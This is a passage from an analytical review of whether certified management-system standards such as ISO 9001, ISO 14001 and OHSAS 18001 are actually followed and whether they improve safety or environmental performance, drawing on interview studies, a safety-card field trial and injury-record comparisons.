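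Open entry makes this difficult. In the model, the club's running cost per member eventually rises as it grows, so profits shrink until members have too little to lose from expulsion. If buyers can see expulsions, firms stop joining before that point because they know widespread cheating would drive buyers away. Otherwise, firms keep joining and cheat, and buyers who foresee this will trust only a club that monitors perfectly or limits its size. ISO 14001 is open to any organization that will bear the cost, and nobody limits the number of certificates. If the model is right, it matters a great deal whether customers find out when a certification body withdraws a certificate.

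Van 't Veld and Kotchen also note that some claims are much cheaper to check than others. A single inspection may establish that a toilet uses little water, but checking that a farm grows its coffee in the shade takes repeated visits. A management system also takes repeated visits to check.

### When a standard covers only process

Potoski and Prakash give several reasons to doubt ISO 14001. It admits firms with poor compliance records, seems to have no means of punishing members that ignore it, and does not require members to show that their compliance has improved. The lack of a required result is a particular problem for the signalling argument because it may leave auditors little to detect. An auditor can compare a measured emission with a limit, but if a site only has to set objectives, hold reviews and correct faults, much of the evidence will be minutes and forms, and p may be low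 even if the auditor is honest.

Some badly run sites could certify without faking. The worked example assumed that a real system costs such a site 150 because it would have to fix expensive faults. If the site can set itself easy objectives instead, a real system might cost it 70, and it would gain 30 by certifying honestly. No value of p would keep it out, since it would be meeting the standard.

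Supporters reply that processes leave more evidence to check than this suggests. The records of a working system have to agree with one another and with what the staff remember. If a log shows a fault in March and a training session in April, the auditor can ask the trainees what they learned. Auditors also return for surveillance visits. If the initial audit and two surveillance visits each had an independent chance of just over 7% of exposing a paper system, their combined chance would reach the 20% that the example requires. The chances are probably not independent, though, because an auditor who accepted last year's records is likely to accept similar ones this year.

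The new edition of ISO 14001 may also give auditors more to examine. According to ISO, it requires documented audit programmes with stated objectives, a more structured management review and a formal approach to planning changes, and it expects top management to take visible ownership of environmental performance. The standard's foreword describes the main changes more modestly, as the adoption of ISO's latest common requirements and the clarification of key topics. The safety evidence gives supporters a better argument. OHSAS 18001 was also a process standard, yet *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) found that certified American workplaces tended to be safer.

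### When certification helps weak performers most

The two arguments for certification can also conflict. Suppose a management system saves the badly run site 60 in waste and repairs, so the net cost of a real system falls from 150 to 90. With the certificate worth 100, the site now has a reason to certify honestly, and if p is above 0.15 it will prefer the real system to a paper one. Certification has then improved how the site is run, but both sites are certified, so a buyer cannot tell from the certificate which is better run. King and colleagues call this a paradox in the design of such standards. The more the required practices help adopters, the less likely a certificate is to identify superior performers. Buyers may add to the problem by pressing their worst suppliers to certify, since those suppliers have the most room to improve.

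Studies of who certifies suggest that this happens in practice. In King and colleagues' sample, facilities that produced more waste than their industry peers were more likely to seek ISO 14001 certification. Prakash and Potoski argue in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006) that the standard appeals more to middling performers than to leaders or laggards. Neither pattern fits the simple version of Spence's model, in which the best performers certify to distinguish themselves.

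King and colleagues conclude, more narrowly, that an ISO 14001 certificate indicates whether a supplier has a working management system. Certified facilities were more likely to report, for example, that internal audits or employee suggestions had led them to cut pollution. Many organizations had adopted such practices before ISO 14001 existed, and the certificate later gave them a credible way to show it. King and colleagues call this "reverse decoupling" because the practice came before its formal symbol.

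## The view that the gap between paper and work is not the main problem

Supporters and critics of certification disagree about how often people follow the certified procedures, but most assume that following them is better. Many safety scientists doubt this, because written procedures never fully describe the work and skilled people often keep it safe by departing from them. Some sociologists instead think that organizations increasingly do follow their procedures, often without knowing whether the procedures achieve anything.

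### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety scientists use "work as imagined" for the work that managers and procedure writers have in mind, and "work as done" for what people do. The two differ even where everyone is conscientious, since nobody writing a procedure can foresee every broken tool or absent colleague. Workers in labour disputes sometimes exploit the difference by "working to rule". They do only what the rules require, and the work slows down or stops.

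Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two models of what rules are for. In Model 1, experts write rules in advance as fixed and comprehensive limits on what workers may do, and violations are bad behavior that managers should suppress. In Model 2, the workers are the experts, rules are local and changeable, and competence is largely the ability to adapt them to varied conditions.

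A Model 1 manager at the software company would treat the Friday forms as violations and perhaps block any release that lacks a form. A Model 2 manager would first ask what the engineers do before a release. An experienced engineer may have found a substitute for review when changes go out while the only reviewer is asleep, such as releasing each change to a few customers first and being ready to undo it. That could be safer than a hurried review. If the engineers have no substitute, a Model 2 manager would not excuse them either.

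In a companion paper, Hale and Borys propose a way of managing rules that draws on both models rather than simply siding with the workers. It centers on monitoring and adapting the rules. Lofquist, Dyson and Trønnes, who studied how three groups at a Norwegian oil and gas company imagined and enacted its safety rules, quote Hale and Borys as advising researchers to "stop bitching about the gap" and start closing it. An organization can close it by changing the rule or the behavior. OHS BoK, an Australian body of knowledge for the safety profession, also treats rules as important controls, especially in high-risk work, though it acknowledges the worry that excessive rules create an illusion of safety.

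### Practical drift

Adaptations that are sensible for each team can be dangerous in combination. Scott Snook, a US Army officer, studied an example in *Friendly Fire* (2000). In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Local practice had slowly moved away from written procedure before the accident, a process Snook called practical drift.

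The process begins when planners write strict rules for situations in which every unit depends on the others. On most days the units work mostly separately, so the rules seem a nuisance, and people replace them with habits that suit their own task. Nothing goes wrong, and newcomers learn the habits as the normal way to work. Then the units suddenly depend on one another, and each follows its own habits while assuming that the others are following the original rules. In Iraq, the helicopter crews habitually kept the radio frequency and identification code meant for flights outside the no-fly zone, while the fighter pilots checked for the code meant for flights inside it.

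The software engineers may know which changes nobody has reviewed yet, but the staff who handle breakdowns at night may not. If the night staff assume that a second engineer has checked everything in use, they may look for the cause of a failure in the wrong place.

### Who can tell adaptation from neglect

A departure from procedure looks like neglect if an accident follows and like skill if years pass without one, but a manager has to judge it before the outcome is known. *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (2022) notes that, unless the difference is obvious, it may be unclear whether people know enough to adapt a procedure or are breaking it needlessly because they mistrust rules.

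Experience is a better guide to some dangers than to others. In *Catching them at it*, an ethnographic study of rule-breaking in British road maintenance, Iszatt-White (2007) considered hazards that even the best practice cannot control and others whose known effects people underestimate. An engineer whose change crashes a website finds out within minutes and can learn from it, but one whose change lets intruders in may find out two years later or never, and could skip reviews for a whole career without any sign of a problem. Skilled judgment therefore deserves more trust when mistakes show up quickly and often than when the rule guards against something rare.

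A manager can still learn a lot in advance. The engineers should be able to explain what the review is meant to prevent and what they do instead, and the people who rely on the review should know that it happens late. A late form alone puts little at risk except the record, but it is neglect, even by an experienced team, if nobody reads the change and the form implies that someone did.

A manager can't assume that anyone chose the gap between paper and work, though. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational companies. They found that when companies let local units respond to outside pressure without coordinating the response across the firm, decoupling can be intentional or can emerge without anyone planning it.

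### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish two things that are easy to confuse when studying compliance. Safety work is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as risk assessments, audits and training. The safety of work is the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance, which may help prevent injuries but also serves other purposes. An organization may do a lot of safety work and remain dangerous. For example, the safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft missed the fire hazard that destroyed one in 2006.

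Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds, according to a critical post on a safety blog, *smoke screen safety*. Social safety work affirms that the organization values safety, demonstrated safety work proves it to outsiders, administrative safety work sets and follows rules, and physical safety work changes the workplace itself. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) observed safety professionals for *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* and found that the professionals concentrated on the social, demonstrated and administrative kinds. They had difficulty doing physical safety work within their organizations and often could not say what a task was meant to achieve.

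According to the blog, safety is helping people to tackle risk, not any of these four things. This objection is about how to define safety, and it does not contradict the observation about how safety professionals spend their time.

At the software company, filling in the form is safety work, while a second engineer's reading of the code contributes to the safety of work. Rae and Provan would therefore care less about when the team fills in the form than about whether the second engineer reads the code and catches faults. Filling in every form on time might impress the auditor without helping the customers.

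### A trial of safety cards

Havinga, Shire and Rae (2022), in *Should We Cut the Cards?*, tested the "Take 5", a common short risk assessment that workers are supposed to complete on site immediately before starting a task. The version they studied, on an Australian infrastructure project, was a card with 11 boxes to tick and a table for listing hazards and the precautions against them. About 80 people worked on the project, 30 to 40 of them on a given day. If they had followed the company's policies strictly, workers would have completed more than 2,000 cards a month. They handed in about 100, despite regular reminders and a monthly prize draw.

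The gap between policy and practice was wide, and the trial tested the effect of closing it. A researcher first observed the site for three months. For the next two weeks, managers enforced a standard of three cards per worker per day, which the workers had agreed to. The managers then made the cards optional, banned them, and made them optional again.

| Phase | Cards handed in |
|---|---|
| Usual practice | About 100 a month |
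| Enforced | 101 a day |
| Optional | 8.7 a day |
| Banned | None reported |
| Optional again | 11.0 a day |

Under enforcement, workers completed nearly all the required cards. But the researchers found no difference in workers' attentiveness between the phases, judging by behavior such as testing equipment, acting as a lookout for a colleague or going back for a forgotten item. They also never saw anyone visibly change a plan while completing a card or just afterwards. Workers did change their plans at other times, such as after looking at the site or talking with a colleague.

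The way workers completed the cards helps to explain this. Most filled them in before the job, often several at once, and one showed the researcher a whole booklet he had already filled in. Cards with future dates lay around the canteen. One worker joked that he could complete a card blind. Sometimes one person completed the cards for a whole group, and a few people wrote theirs after the job. Workers commonly listed controls they did not use and left out ones they did.

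Workers who defended the cards thought the cards helped other people or would help with other tasks. Experienced workers recommended them for novices but said they had learned from mentors themselves. The researchers call this the "Not for Me" effect. As with the security analysts' mistake about share buybacks, people who saw little value in something supported it because of what they believed about others.

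The cards did serve one purpose, which was to protect people from blame. During the ban, a crew facing a risky and unfamiliar job completed cards anyway, to "cover their ass". When heavy pipes later fell off a crane in an accident involving the same crew, site managers told them to fill in a card for the same reason. Workers also said it was common to correct or write a card after an accident, and sometimes to alter the scene to suggest that more controls had been in place. Workers reported no other case of changing a worksite because of a card.

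Havinga and colleagues conclude emphatically that Take 5 does not improve safety. Their evidence is good but supports a narrower conclusion. They did not measure injuries, and a site of 80 people would probably have had too few for a comparison. They gave the top grade for attentiveness to any behavior they saw more than 50 times in a phase, so a rise from 60 to 120 would not have shown. Some of the behaviors, such as eating and calling a colleague "bro", have no obvious connection with hazards. The study had too few novices to test whether the cards teach anything. One of the researchers, Rae, had also co-written the theory that the results support. The absence of any visible change of plan is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on the grading.

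A more basic difficulty is that enforcement got workers to complete the required number of cards, but not at the required time. They were supposed to look at the site first, and most completed the card before doing so. The trial therefore cannot show whether cards completed as required would help. Havinga and colleagues reply that conditions were close to ideal, because the workers had agreed to the standard, a researcher was watching, and enforcement was to last only a short time. If people misuse the cards even then, they are likely to misuse them anywhere. This is a strong argument against requiring the cards, but it leaves open whether the procedure itself is useless.

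### When people follow procedures that may not work

If each card took the five minutes its name suggests, enforcement would have used more than eight hours of work a day at the site. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that burdens of this kind are now a bigger problem than unfollowed rules. As demands for accountability grow, organizations face more pressure to do what their policies say. But in many areas nobody can establish whether the policy serves its goal, and the result is means-ends decoupling.

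Bromley and Powell expect three consequences when organizations follow procedures whose link to results is unclear. The organizations become more complex internally as they try to monitor and evaluate these procedures. They keep reforming themselves, which makes sense if no result can show whether the last reform worked. They also divert resources from their core goals. Bromley and Powell consider this form of decoupling more common than the gap between policy and practice, but they base this on a review of existing research, not a count of organizations.

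Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, looked for both kinds of decoupling in a random sample of 200 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. They asked the leaders about strategic plans, which funders often require. Of these charities, 93 had a plan or were writing their first. Some lacked the will or the skill to carry out their plans. Others made planning a routine, although its connection with the charity's main purpose was tenuous or unclear. Bromley and colleagues call this routine "symbolic implementation". Research on certification uses the same term for nearly the opposite, having a certificate without the daily practice. The study relies mainly on interviews with the leaders, so it is better evidence of why they plan than of whether planning helps.

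Research on corporate social responsibility has a similar limitation. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues that researchers need to study how companies' social responsibility activities affect society and the environment, as well as whether companies carry them out.

Even if the software team started completing its forms on time, Bromley and Powell would still ask how many faults the reviews catch and whether the company had ever checked. Meyer and Rowan noted in 1977 that some decisions organizations carry out have uncertain consequences, but most later research concentrated on rules that people do not follow.

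### Whether stricter rules defeat their purpose

Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, goes further and argues that the remedy for one kind of decoupling can worsen the other. His examples are voluntary sustainability standards such as Fairtrade. He calls a field opaque when observers struggle to see what people do, work out what causes what, and measure the results. In such a field, companies may fail to comply because they overlook what matters, do not know how to comply, or see a chance to cheat. Those who run the standard respond with specific and uniform rules, strong incentives backed by inspection, and training in "best practices". Wijen thinks these measures produce compliance.

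Wijen argues that the same measures can undermine the goal because a rule that solves one problem may create another elsewhere, and rules that suit one region may not suit another. Strict rules also prevent people from using better methods that the rule-makers did not think of. A ban on child labour is meant to protect children, but in a report by critics of Fairtrade that Wijen quotes, many small farmers said that enforcing the ban could reduce their families' income and with it their children's chances of going to school.

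Wijen offers no data of his own, and the farmers described a risk, not a measured effect. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) object in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* that the two kinds of decoupling rest on incompatible theories. Even if they are right, researchers can still ask separately whether people follow a rule and whether following it helps.

A later paper, *Issue opacity and sustainability standard effectiveness*, narrows the claim considerably. It proposes that strict rules work well where the issue is transparent, or where the difficulty lies in how people interpret and act on it, but that they are counterproductive where the issue is part of a complex, varied and changing setting. By this reasoning, a factory should strictly enforce a rule that workers cut the power before repairing a machine, because the danger and the remedy are well understood. A uniform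 rule for assessing every possible hazard on a building site is much less promising.

Stricter enforcement can also reveal that a rule was already useless. As long as the software team skips many of its reviews, nobody can tell whether faults get through because reviews do not work or because they do not happen. If faults still get through once every review takes place on time, that is evidence that the reviews do not work. An observer could easily mistake this discovery for Wijen's trade-off.

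The trade-off can be real, however, when time is short. Suppose the team makes 100 risky changes a month and has 2,400 minutes to review them. It reviews 60 changes for 40 minutes each and skips the rest. If a 40-minute review catches half the faults in a change, and faults are spread evenly across the changes, the team catches 30% of all faults. If managers then block every release that lacks a review, each change gets 24 minutes.

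| Share of faults a 24-minute review catches | Changes reviewed, before and after | Faults caught, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% → 100% | 30% → 20% |
| 30% | 60% → 100% | 30% → 30% |
| 40% | 60% → 100% | 30% → 40% |

Compliance becomes perfect in every row, but the software becomes safer only in the last. Which row applies depends on how quickly reviewers find faults. If they find them fastest in the first few minutes, spreading the time more thinly helps. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes just to understand a change, it probably does harm. Harm is also more likely if the team had been saving its careful reviews for the most dangerous changes, as skilled engineers might. The company could avoid the trade-off by paying for another 1,600 minutes of review a month, enough to give every change the full 40 minutes.

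## What interviews inside certified organizations found

Researchers can't tell whether a certified procedure works unless they know whether people follow it, and certified organizations have little reason to disclose that people don't. A quality manager who receives a questionnaire will probably give the official answer. Some researchers have therefore interviewed people at length from a small number of certified organizations, and a few have also watched the work.

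### Why German firms wanted the certificate

For *Zwischen Showbusiness und Galeere* ("Between Show Business and the Galley"), Walgenbach (1998) interviewed the quality managers of 37 German companies, divisions and profit centres certified to the ISO 9000 standards. Eleven of these units mainly made hardware, nine made software, seven made processed materials and ten sold services. The interviews lasted from one and a half to four hours, and Walgenbach recorded and transcribed all but two.

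In 30 of the 37 units, the main goal was to get the certificate. Only eight managers said that an explicit customer demand had prompted them, and one of those units had been asked for its certificate only once, after it was certified. Fifteen managers described a trend they thought was coming. One said that ISO had settled over Germany like a cloud when nobody quite knew what it was. Another said that a competitor in the building behind his already had a certificate. In seven units, the parent company had ordered certification.

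This is close to the mixture of imitation and coercion that DiMaggio and Powell described. The later change in goals fits the theory less well. In 19 of the 34 interviews that covered changing goals, the manager said the unit began to pursue internal goals, such as smoother processes, only while implementing the standard or after certification. The same organization often wanted legitimacy first and efficiency later, whereas in the usual account early adopters want efficiency and late adopters want legitimacy.

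Cost was one reason managers used their certified systems. The head of a 12-employee consulting firm reported spending more than 500,000 marks on its certificate, and several managers said they could not justify such sums for a piece of paper. As Tolbert and Zucker suspected, people have a reason to get some use out of a formality when it is expensive. Others said they had underestimated what the system could do for them.

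### Rules for work that hardly existed

The edition of ISO 9001 then in force had 20 groups of requirements, written with manufacturers in mind. Twenty-five of the managers told Walgenbach that at least one group was irrelevant or made no sense for their unit. Most units tried to comply anyway. One unit bought nothing for the service it sold, so it documented how it bought desks. Another had no products to maintain, so it declared that looking after customers was its "maintenance". A small firm inspected its 15 measuring instruments, which mattered little to its work, because it needed something to show the auditor.

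The quality manuals also suited the auditor more than the staff. In 27 units the manual followed the order of the standard, although ten managers would have preferred one organized around their own processes. One auditor told his client that he liked to go chapter by chapter because he could then match his list of questions to the manual. Twenty-nine managers rated their manual as low in information, and units typically updated it once a year, shortly before the next audit.

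Much of this decoupling is fairly harmless. A bank endangers nobody by having an elaborate rule about measuring instruments it does not own. But such rules use up staff time, and employees may conclude from them that the system is for show, which could make them less likely to take the useful rules seriously.

### Whether staff "lived" the system

The more serious gaps are in procedures that the quality managers did want staff to follow. The managers said staff should "live" the system. Walgenbach found that staff in 21 of the 37 units did not do so consistently. Interviews in four more units contained signs of the same problem, and interviews in another nine contained no evidence either way. The share of units with a gap was therefore at least 57%, and would be 92% if all 13 of these units had one too.

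Those percentages come from a measure that can make a disciplined organization look decoupled, because a unit could enter the group of 21 through one clear statement about one part of its work. Suppose staff follow a procedure 95% of the time and the manager can remember 20 occasions when it applied. If the lapses are independent, the chance of at least one lapse in those 20 occasions is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

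Some of the managers' complaints, however, do describe settled habits. Managers said that employees, colleagues and sometimes top management had not read the documents, and that nobody reported changes in how people worked, so the documents fell out of date. These lasting gaps are hard for insiders to notice, because a person who has never read the procedure cannot know that the work departs from it.

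Nearly all the managers had met resistance to the standard, from delay to open doubts about its point. Many used internal audits to deal with departures from the procedures. Twelve described these audits as a way to check that staff followed them, and twelve as a way to update the documents. One manager from a head office said the audits gave him a pretext to visit a highly profitable branch that would otherwise have had no reason to listen to him. This supports the argument that certification gives quality staff standing they would otherwise lack. But this use of certification is less benign than its supporters usually suggest. Walgenbach argues that top management could present closer control of employees as an outside requirement and so meet less opposition.

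Many units therefore had both a facade and a working control system under the same certificate. The paper's title comes from a manager who said that if employees are not motivated, the whole thing turns into either show business or a galley.

### Certified firms that did not ask for certificates

The German managers who discussed their own suppliers knew exactly what it took to get a certificate, but few relied on one when buying. Of these 35 managers, 32 did not require suppliers to be certified, although five of the 32 asked whether they were. The other three preferred certified suppliers where possible.

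Walgenbach (2001) concluded in *The production of distrust by means of producing trust* that certification in Germany did not create the intended trust between customers and suppliers. The organizations still saw introducing the standards as positive, because it gave them an occasion to put their affairs in order. The later paper may well draw on the same fieldwork, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

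Walgenbach's explanation is simpler than the one a supporter of signalling theory could give. If a manual contains almost nothing, a certificate confirming that the firm follows it gives customers little information, and a worried customer still has to visit the firm to check. A supporter of signalling theory could answer that firms need certificates mainly for suppliers they cannot visit, and that many of these German firms probably knew their suppliers well. King and colleagues' finding about distant buyers fits that answer.

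### Interviews away from the workplace

Quality managers are responsible for the system under discussion, which makes their accounts of it harder to rely on. Boiral (2003), in *ISO 9000*, instead conducted almost 50 interviews with managers and employees of organizations certified to the ISO 9000 standards, meeting them outside their workplaces. He sorted the respondents into three groups by their attitudes. The quality enthusiasts tended to repeat managers' success stories about quality programmes, the ceremonial integrators went along with the system for appearances, and the dissidents objected to it. Many respondents were critical of the system, and support for it was often superficial.

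The other interviewees did not share the enthusiasts' account, so a researcher who interviews only a company's most willing representative may get a badly skewed picture. Boiral compares certification to a rite of passage, which people get through in different ways depending on how much they believe in it.

Superficial support does not prove decoupling, because Boiral grouped people by their opinions, which can differ from their conduct. At the software company with the Friday forms, an engineer who thinks the review rule is pointless may still follow it, while a colleague who praises it may be the one who signs on Friday. Boiral also grouped individuals rather than organizations.

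Boiral and Roy's *ISO 9000* (2007), a study of how motives for certification relate to performance, later replaced the ceremonial integrators with two groups, ISO integrators and ritual integrators. The change suggests that the ceremonial group had included people who differed in important ways, perhaps including some who made fairly serious use of a standard they had not wanted.

### Which requirements organizations set aside

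Georgiev and Georgiev (2023), in *Decoupling of a management standard*, compared 21 Bulgarian organizations certified to the 2008 edition of ISO 9001. They found that managers adopted the formal requirements, obtained the certificate, and then deliberately replaced some of the requirements with informal practices. This stood out in two areas, top management commitment and documented information.

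Top management commitment and record-keeping are both plausible places to find a gap between procedure and practice. An organization can show commitment with a signature and the minutes of a review, regardless of what its managers do for the rest of the year. Keeping records takes time every day and often benefits someone other than the person doing it. These gaps also matter because the rest of the system depends on both. If staff do not keep the records, there is little to check in the plan-do-check-act cycle, and if top management ignores the audit results, nobody acts on them.

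Georgiev and Georgiev see this partly as a fault of the standard and recommend a more flexible one. The 2026 edition is somewhat more flexible, since it requires documents only to the extent necessary. A more flexible standard would narrow the measured gap between procedures and practice, but partly because it would require less.

A study in Greece provides evidence that even a superficial system can have some value. Chountalas, Magoutas and Zografaki (2019), in *The heterogeneous implementation of ISO 9001 in service-oriented organizations*, studied five certified service organizations. They interviewed upper managers and employees, read documents and observed the work, so they could compare what people said with what they did. Implementation ranged from superficial to substantive, depending on the organization's experience, its reasons for certifying, its idea of quality and its commitment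 to change.

Even superficial adoption led to beneficial changes, at least to a moderate degree. The German interviews suggest how this could happen. Twenty-nine of the 37 units had to create or substantially rework at least one of the required elements, and most had never done internal audits. A firm that analyses customer complaints for the first time may learn why customers complain, even if it does so only to satisfy an auditor. The organizations in the Greek study that followed the standard strictly also had difficulties, such as balancing standardization with flexibility and getting staff to prevent problems.

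The study covered only five organizations, too few to show how often superficial adoption helps. All five were certified, so the study also cannot show that certification caused the changes. Still, the finding gives reason to doubt the assumption that symbolic implementation is useless.

### How far to trust the interviews

The best argument for long interviews is that managers' answers changed when Walgenbach asked follow-up questions. Most of the quality managers first told him that the standard had required no fundamental changes to their organization. They described the new posts, audits and tasks only when he pressed them. One manager first cited customer demands, but further questioning showed that these were guesses about where the market was heading. A questionnaire would have recorded only the first answers. In a 1992 survey by the German industry federation BDI, which Walgenbach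 cites, 70% of firms said that their customers required proof of a certified system, at least in part. Walgenbach found eight explicit demands in 37 interviews. His sample was different, but the result suggests that many of the firms in the BDI survey were reporting something vaguer than an explicit demand.

Interviews still capture only what people choose to say. When quality managers admit that staff ignore the system, they are more credible because the admission goes against their own interest. But they are also complaining about colleagues, and people who spend their days chasing others for paperwork may exaggerate how little of it gets done. Boiral's respondents could speak more freely away from work, but he could not check their accounts by watching them work. Only the Greek study combined interviews with observation of the work.

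None of these samples was random. Walgenbach sought a mixture of products and sizes, and tried to include organizations whose employees had sat on the committees that wrote the standards. He found that these differences had little effect. Choosing organizations this way helps test whether a pattern holds in different settings, but it is a poor way to estimate a percentage. Organizations that let a researcher in may also be more confident than those that refuse, in which case the true gaps are wider.

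Many of the organizations were also early adopters, so the interviews could overstate or understate decoupling. A new system has had little time to become routine, and the equal-opportunity officers Lauren Edelman studied needed years to change practice. But a new system also gets attention that it may lose by its tenth year. Fourteen of the German managers described a race to be certified before their rivals, which is over now that more than two million sites hold ISO 9001 certificates. The standard these managers dealt with also required more paperwork than the present one.

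Studies in several countries, using different methods, leave little doubt that certified organizations can depart from their procedures for years and keep the certificate. They also found organizations that used their systems seriously, so part of the evidence contradicts the claim that certification is nearly always for show. The studies give almost no basis for estimating whether 20% or 80% of certified sites are decoupled.

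### What it would take to measure how common the gap is

A credible estimate would start with a random sample of certified sites, drawn separately for each country, site size and certification body. Making the sample large enough is the easy part. If Walgenbach's 37 units had been a random sample, the margin of error on his 57% would have been about 16 percentage points either way. With 400 sites, it would be about 5 points.

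Refusals are a much bigger problem. Suppose researchers approach 400 sites, 240 let them in, and 120 of those, or half, have a serious gap. The true share across all 400 sites could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the 160 that refused has a gap, to 70%, if all of them do. More careful work at the visited sites would not narrow that range. The researchers would need a partner, such as a large buyer or an accreditation body, that can make access a condition of something the site wants and would agree in advance to publish whatever they found.

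The researchers would also have to decide before the first visit what counts as a gap. They could pick a few important procedures at each site and sample 20 recent occasions when each should have been followed. At the software company, they would take 20 risky changes from the release log and check whether a second engineer read each one before it went out. They could not rely on the forms for this, since the team fills them in for the auditor. The log of who opened the code, and when, would be much better evidence, as would confidential interviews held away from the office.

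The result for each site would be a rate, such as 13 reviews out of 20, rather than a verdict on whether the site is decoupled, so readers could apply their own threshold. Repeating the visits at short notice two or three years later would distinguish a bad month from a lasting habit. It would also show whether the later turn towards efficiency that Walgenbach described is typical, or whether most systems decay after certification.

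## Whether certified sites perform better

Interviews can show whether people follow certified procedures, but not whether the procedures do any good. Injury and pollution records can help show that. If certified systems work, certified sites should have fewer injuries or lower emissions than they would have had without certification. Certification should make little difference if nearly all the systems exist only on paper.

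### Why a raw comparison misleads

The simplest test is to compare certified sites with uncertified ones, but the two groups may differ in other ways. In a hypothetical sample, most workers at certified firms might be builders and most at uncertified firms might be shop staff.

| | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries per 100 building workers | 10 | 12 |
| Injuries per 100 shop workers | 2 | 3 |
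| Share of workers who are builders | 80% | 20% |
| Injuries per 100 workers overall | 8.4 | 4.8 |

The certified firms are safer in both industries, yet they have 75% more injuries overall because more of them do building work, which is more dangerous than shop work. A comparison can also make certification look more effective than it is. If well-run factories certify more often because it costs them less, certified factories will have fewer injuries even if certification changes nothing.

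Certified and uncertified sites can differ because certification changed the certified ones (a treatment effect) or because the two groups already differed beforehand (a selection effect). Studies of OHSAS 18001, the workplace safety standard that preceded ISO 45001, have found selection in both directions. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) compared 51 Spanish industries and found more certificates in those with more minor and serious accidents. In the United States, Viswanathan and colleagues found that the standard attracted workplaces with fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Both findings can be true if dangerous industries certify most and, within each industry, safer firms are the most likely to certify.

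### Comparing changes instead of levels

Researchers deal with selection mainly by combining matching with difference-in-differences. They match each certified site with an uncertified one of similar size in the same industry, ideally with a similar injury record, and then compare how much each group changed over the same period. The figures below, again invented, are injuries per 100 workers.

| | Before | After | Change |
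|---|---|---|---|
| Certified sites | 8.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 |
| Matched uncertified sites | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 |

Injuries at the certified sites fell from 8.0 to 6.0 per 100 workers. At similar uncertified sites, injuries fell by 0.5, so the certified sites would probably have had 7.5 per 100 workers without certification. Certification therefore reduced injuries by an estimated 1.5 per 100 workers, or 20%.

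The estimate depends on the assumption that certified and uncertified sites would have changed by the same amount if neither had certified, which nobody can check directly. Suppose a factory hires a new manager who cares about safety. In the same year, the manager replaces the old machine guards and applies for a certificate. Injuries fall because of the guards, but the estimate includes the drop as an effect of certification. Matching sites on past injuries does not help here, because the factory's record looked ordinary until the manager arrived. Matching helps more with factories that certify after an unusually bad year and whose injuries would probably have fallen the next year anyway.

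### Injuries at certified workplaces

The best American evidence uses both methods. Viswanathan and colleagues obtained private client data for 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies and linked them to the injury figures that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects from individual workplaces. The study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI, a British certification body. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

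Employers supply these injury figures themselves, and they leave many injuries out. David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety regulator, told Congress that the Bureau estimates its survey captures between 40% and 70% of cases. Under-reporting does not distort the 20% reduction if it stays the same at both groups of sites. But if certified sites went from recording 60% of their injuries to recording 48%, recorded injuries would fall by 20% even if the actual number of injuries had not changed. A working safety system should instead increase the share of injuries recorded, since it encourages staff to report accidents, and in that case the true benefit is larger than 20%.

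Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance*, tested the ceremonial account more directly. They reasoned that if firms certify only for appearances, sales might rise because customers want the certificate, but safety, productivity and profitability should stay the same. In their sample of 211 listed American manufacturers, all four improved after certification. The gains were larger where production was more complex or had less slack between its steps, which suggests certification helped most where work is hardest to control. But firms that are improving in every respect may also be more likely to certify, which would produce much the same result.

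Canadian provinces award a Certificate of Recognition (COR) to employers whose safety management systems pass an audit. COR is not an ISO standard, but it works similarly, and compensation claims give researchers records for thousands of firms. McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues (2018) studied Alberta in *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program*. Macpherson and McLeod (2026) applied the same design to Ontario in *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to…*, matching 346 certified firms with 310 uncertified ones.

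| Province | Years | Injuries with time off work | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta | 2001–2015 | 14% lower | Disabling injuries 3% lower |
| Ontario | 2009–2020 | 28% lower | High-impact injuries 20% lower; injuries without time off unchanged |

Alberta counts an injury as disabling if the worker takes time off or returns to modified duties. Disabling injuries fell much less than injuries with time off, so part of the apparent gain probably came from giving injured workers lighter tasks instead of sending them home. This may be good for the workers, but it does not reduce the number of injuries. Employers have a financial reason to do it, because a certified firm can get back up to 20% of its insurance premium if it brings its claim costs below a target.

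The Ontario study does not rule out relabelling either. Suppose firms there had 2 injuries with time off and 8 without for every 100 workers. If certified firms had moved 28% of the workers who would have taken time off to light duties instead, injuries without time off would have risen from 8 to 8.56, or 7%. The study's estimate of no change has a margin of about 8% either way, so it could easily have missed such a rise. The drop in high-impact injuries is harder to explain by relabelling, provided that serious injuries keep people at home whatever the employer offers. In the American study, relabelling is an unlikely explanation, because total cases and cases with restricted duties both fell.

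The Canadian studies also found effects in different industries. In Alberta, certification had its largest effects in manufacturing, trade and transportation. In Ontario, it had an effect only in construction, and Macpherson and McLeod warn that unmeasured selection may explain some of that benefit. A newer Ontario programme pays firms as they progress rather than when they finish. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (2026) found some evidence that this programme had an effect, but only among certain kinds of firm and for certain injuries.

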